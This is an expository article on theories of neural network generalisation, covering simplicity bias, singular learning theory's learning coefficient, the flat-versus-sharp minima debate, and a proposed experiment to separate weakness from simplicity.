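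If a map from inputs to outputs is simple, its common outputs always have short descriptions. Anyone who knows the map can run it on every input, list the outputs with their frequencies, and give each output x a codeword of about −log₂ P(x) bits, where P(x) is the fraction of inputs that produce x. An output that comes from one input in 1,000 then takes about 10 bits to specify, plus the description of the map. An output with no short description must therefore be rare.

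The bound also requires a nonlinear map with many more inputs than outputs. The map shouldn't produce many outputs like the digits of π, which a short program can print but compression methods can't shorten.

Dingle and colleagues tested the bound on several scientific models. In a model of how RNA molecules of 55 units fold, half of all sequences folded into fewer than 0.1% of the possible shapes, and these common shapes were simple. They found the same pattern in models of daily biological rhythms, financial trading and plant growth. They also tested maps based on a 32 × 32 matrix. With a random matrix, some outputs were far more common than others, but the common ones weren't especially simple. The common outputs tended to be simple when the matrix itself had a short description. *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity* lists later examples, including protein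 structures and deep neural networks.

The bound is only an upper limit, so a simple output can still be rare. Complicated outputs can also be more common as a group than simple ones, because there are many more of them.

### Occam's razor in neural networks

Training adjusts a neural network's many numerical parameters until the network fits its examples. Large networks can fit the same examples in an enormous number of ways, most of which would fail on new cases. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) investigates why training usually finds one that works.

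The study mainly used functions that turn seven binary digits into one. There are 128 possible inputs, so each function is a table of 128 binary digits, and there are 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) functions. The study measured a function's complexity by applying a Lempel–Ziv compression measure to its table. In the main experiment, the networks trained on 64 inputs and then predicted the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit 64 examples perfectly, and a learner that picked one of them at random would do no better than chance on the other 64 inputs.

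Mingard and colleagues varied the spread of the random starting parameters to change the networks' preference for simple functions without changing anything else. Before any training, a ten-layer network strongly favored simple functions when the spread was 1, and less strongly when it was 8. They then trained each kind of network from 1,000 different starting points. The networks with the stronger preference generalized much better on simple targets, but both kinds did badly on very complex ones.

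The size of the preference matters because the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If each function's probability falls as 2^(−K), the two effects cancel, and an untrained network is about equally likely to produce a function at each level of complexity. This is nearly what happened with a spread of 1. If the probability falls only as 2^(−0.8K), functions 100 bits more complex are, as a group, about a million times as likely, because 2^(0.2 × 100) = 2^20.

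With a spread of 8, the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as probable as the average function, but this was not enough to offset the number of complex functions. In a test with 100 training examples and 10,000 samples, networks with a spread of 8 found only solutions with a complexity above about 70, while networks with a spread of 1 found only solutions below that level.

The pattern also appeared in image recognition. Mingard and colleagues trained networks on 1,000 images of handwritten digits from MNIST and 5,000 small photographs from CIFAR-10. Errors rose as the starting spread increased. In the MNIST tests, corrupting a quarter or half of the labels made the target more complex and reduced the advantage of a strong preference for simplicity. These networks were too large for the full probability calculations, so the explanation for the image results relies on the networks'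 similarity to the smaller system.

Weakness does not easily explain the results for binary functions. Each function gives exactly one answer for each input, so all the functions that fit the examples permit the same number of input-output pairs and are equally weak. (Neither paper makes this inference.) Yet a preference for simple functions still helps when the target is simple.

However, the experiment's complexity measure depends on the order in which the 128 inputs appear in the table. If we shuffled them, "copy the first digit" would score as random under the compression method, although the network's behavior would be the same. Mingard and colleagues also measured the preference mainly in untrained networks, and they expect training to add other useful preferences, especially in large language models.

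### The learning coefficient

A network's parameters can vary continuously, so we can't count the settings that produce a function. Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed, instead measures the volume of parameters whose loss is within ε of the lowest possible. As ε shrinks, this volume shrinks roughly as ε^λ, where λ is called the learning coefficient. Some simple cases where the lowest loss is zero show how λ works.

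| Loss | Adjustable parameters | λ | Reduction in volume when ε falls by a factor of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| w² | w | 1/2 | 100 times |
| w⁴ | w | 1/4 | 10 times |
| u² + w² | u and w | 1 | 10,000 times |
| w² | u and w, but u has no effect | 1/2 | 100 times |

In ordinary statistical models, λ is half the number of parameters. In neural networks it can be much smaller, because many parameters have little effect or can compensate for one another. A low λ therefore means the model behaves as if it had fewer parameters.

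The learning coefficient also determines how much a learner loses by not knowing the best parameters. After n examples, the parameters that still fit well are those whose average loss is within about 1/n of the minimum. Their volume is roughly n^(−λ), and the learner's total extra loss is roughly the negative logarithm of that volume, λ log n. For a coin with an unknown bias, λ is 1/2, which gives the ½ log n used to state the bias in a minimum description length code.

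Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, connected this quantity to Solomonoff's prior M. For n independent examples Xⁿ from a suitable source, they proved that

−log M(Xⁿ) ≤ n · L(w₀) + λ · log n − (m − 1) · log log n + a bounded term

L(w₀) is the average log loss of the best parameters w₀ on the data, and m is a whole number in a smaller correction term. The last term stays bounded in probability as n grows. Solomonoff's prior therefore loses at most about λ log n more than the best parameters in the model.

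The main difficulty was that M is a sum over separate programs, while the volume calculation is an integral over continuous parameters. Troiani and Murfet constructed a single program that uses random digits to choose a small box of parameters, then prints data according to the model at the center of the box. As it prints more data, it keeps choosing smaller boxes inside the first one, so that rounding changes the log loss on example t by at most 1/t². These errors total at most π²/6, or about 1.64, however long the data are, so the program's probabilities stay within a factor of about 5.2 of the Bayesian ones. M includes this program with a fixed weight, so the bound follows by dominance.

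The theorem applies to models whose parameters lie in a bounded region and whose probabilities are computable, change smoothly enough with the parameters, and never come too close to zero. Under these conditions, a low learning coefficient guarantees a short description of the data, but the description can also be short when the coefficient is high.

M contains the hypothesis "this coin lands heads exactly 30% of the time". If that is true, M's extra loss never exceeds a constant, whereas the bound in the theorem keeps growing as ½ log n. By dominance, the same holds whenever a program can compute the best parameters. The theorem does not include this comparison. The bound is still useful when the exact parameters take many bits to state. If they need 10,000 bits and λ is 50, the term λ log n is only about 1,000 bits after a million examples.

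### Flat minima and reparameterisation

The curvature of a network's loss is a simpler measure of how precisely its parameters must be set. Training moves the parameters toward a minimum, where no small change to them reduces the loss. The minimum is flat if the loss stays low over a wide region around it, and sharp if the loss rises quickly. Many researchers believe that networks at flat minima generalise better, partly because their parameters can be specified with fewer digits, which makes their description shorter.

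Laurent Dinh and colleagues made an influential objection in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017), showing that a different choice of parameters for the same functions can change which functions look flat. Suppose a network multiplies its input by w, replaces any negative result with 0, and multiplies by v. If we make w ten times as large and v ten times as small, every output stays the same. But if the only training example has input 1 and target 1, the loss is (vw − 1)², and its curvature in the direction of v rises from 2 at w = v = 1 to 200 at w = 10 and v = 0.1.

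The rescaling argument shows that sharpness alone can't make a network generalise badly, but not that flat minima generalise badly or that ordinary training would reach the rescaled network. The argument doesn't apply to the learning coefficient, because a smooth change of parameters multiplies small volumes by a limited factor and leaves the exponent λ unchanged.

Later researchers designed measures of sharpness that such rescaling doesn't affect. In the preprint *A Function Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) used two of these measures and a third based on small changes to the parameters. They trained image classifiers with several standard methods for improving generalisation, starting each method from the same ten sets of parameters. The table shows some of their results for CIFAR-10. Augmentation means randomly rotating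 and cropping the training images, and SAM is a training method meant to find flat minima. For both measures in the table, a higher value means a sharper minimum. The training accuracies are calculated from the reported test accuracies and gaps.

| Training method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Fisher–Rao norm | Relative flatness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 100% | 72.0% | 0.03 | 35 |
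| SAM | 100% | 79.4% | 0.11 | 75 |
| Augmentation | 99% | 88.6% | 3.94 | 2,903 |
| Augmentation and SAM | 98% | 90.8% | 5.57 | 4,971 |

The most accurate networks were also the sharpest, and even SAM made the minima sharper. Mason-Williams and colleagues suggest that sharpness reflects the complexity of the learned function, and that methods such as SAM help networks learn more complex functions. Mingard and colleagues explain generalisation in almost the opposite way, though the two groups measure different things.

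Part of the pattern may have a simpler explanation. The baseline networks fitted every training example. When a network is almost certain of every correct label, its loss is close to zero, so small changes to its parameters may have little effect, and its minimum looks flat. The networks trained with augmentation fitted the original images less completely, so the comparison is not between hypotheses that fit the data equally well.

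The results also varied between datasets. On TinyImageNet, a harder image dataset, SAM alone raised test accuracy from 50.3% to 53.7% and made the minima slightly flatter, while augmentation made them much sharper and barely improved accuracy. Andriushchenko (2023) had already found several cases in which networks at sharper minima made fewer errors on data unlike their training data. *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* (Liang, 2025) explains theoretically how flat minima can fail when the inputs have many dimensions. Flatness therefore seems an unreliable guide to generalisation, although it may help in particular settings.

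### Weakness and flatness on MNIST

In *Are Flat Minima an Illusion?*, a March 2026 preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Bennett proposes that weakness explains the successes of flat minima. He defines a network's weakness as the volume of completions compatible with its learned function. He argues that flatness is a form of simplicity and depends on how we write down the parameters, whereas weakness depends only on what the network does.

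This argument rules out parameter curvature as a fundamental cause, but it doesn't favor weakness over every kind of simplicity. The complexity of a network's outputs, which Mingard and colleagues measured, also stays the same when we rescale the network's parameters.

Bennett compared how well weakness, sharpness and simplicity predicted generalisation across 100 networks with the same architecture and training. On MNIST, the rank correlation with generalisation was 0.374 for weakness and −0.226 for sharpness, while simplicity had no detectable correlation (p = 0.848). On Fashion-MNIST, the correlation for weakness was 0.384, and simplicity was somewhat predictive.

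The correlations for weakness are unlikely to be due to chance, but a correlation of 0.374 accounts for only about 14% of the variation in rank. The negative correlation for sharpness means that flatter networks also tended to generalise better, as supporters of flat minima would expect. By a standard approximation, the 95% range is about 0.19 to 0.53 for weakness and 0.03 to 0.40 for flatness. These ranges overlap considerably, so 100 networks are not enough to show clearly that weakness is the better predictor.

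The results also depend on how one measures weakness in a neural network, which Bennett himself has called an open problem. A different measure could change the ranking of the networks.

His other experiment varied the amount of data. Researchers often attribute differences in accuracy between batch sizes (the number of examples a network processes before each update) to flatness. In this experiment, the difference fell from 1.6 percentage points with 2,000 training images to 0.02 with 60,000. Bennett describes the difference as an advantage for large batches, although earlier work had found that large batches tend to hurt generalisation. He concludes that flatness can't be a cause, because its predictive power depends on the amount of data.

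Flatness could still help networks generalize even if the size of its effect depends on the amount of data. With 60,000 images, almost any reasonable network classifies MNIST digits very accurately, so flatness or any other property can make little difference. Bennett's test would also count against weakness, because its advantage over short descriptions in his binary addition experiments grew from almost nothing to nearly threefold as the number of examples increased.

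Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) explain the role of data differently in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*. They measured the volumes of minima with different amounts of training data and found sharp minima that generalise well but are so small that training is unlikely to find them. More data changes the loss so that these minima become larger relative to the others. If so, batch size might matter less with 60,000 images because the good minima are already easy to find.

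### Separating the explanations

Short hypotheses are often weak and often easy for a network to reach, so an experiment has to vary these properties separately. Mingard and colleagues did part of this by changing how easily networks reached simple functions while every function remained equally weak. An experiment is still needed to vary weakness among functions that are equally complex and equally easy to reach.

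One could do this with a small network that has four binary inputs and two outputs, one for "0 is allowed" and the other for "1 is allowed". The network could then permit one answer, both or neither for each of the 16 possible inputs. Its weakness would be the number of answers it permits, and one could measure the complexity of its table as before. Sampling parameter settings at random would show which tables many settings produce. Simple outputs can be rare, so one should be able to find equally simple tables that differ in how many settings produce them.

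If weakness causes generalisation, then among tables with the same complexity and number of settings, those that permit more answers for unseen inputs should succeed more often. If the number of settings explains the link, simple tables should lose their advantage once that number is held fixed, but if simplicity itself matters, they should keep some advantage on simple targets.

The targets should come from problems people already want to solve, because choosing them uniformly would build in one of Bennett's assumptions. The score should be how often a network permits the correct answers and no others, because counting networks that also permit wrong answers would favor weak networks from the start.
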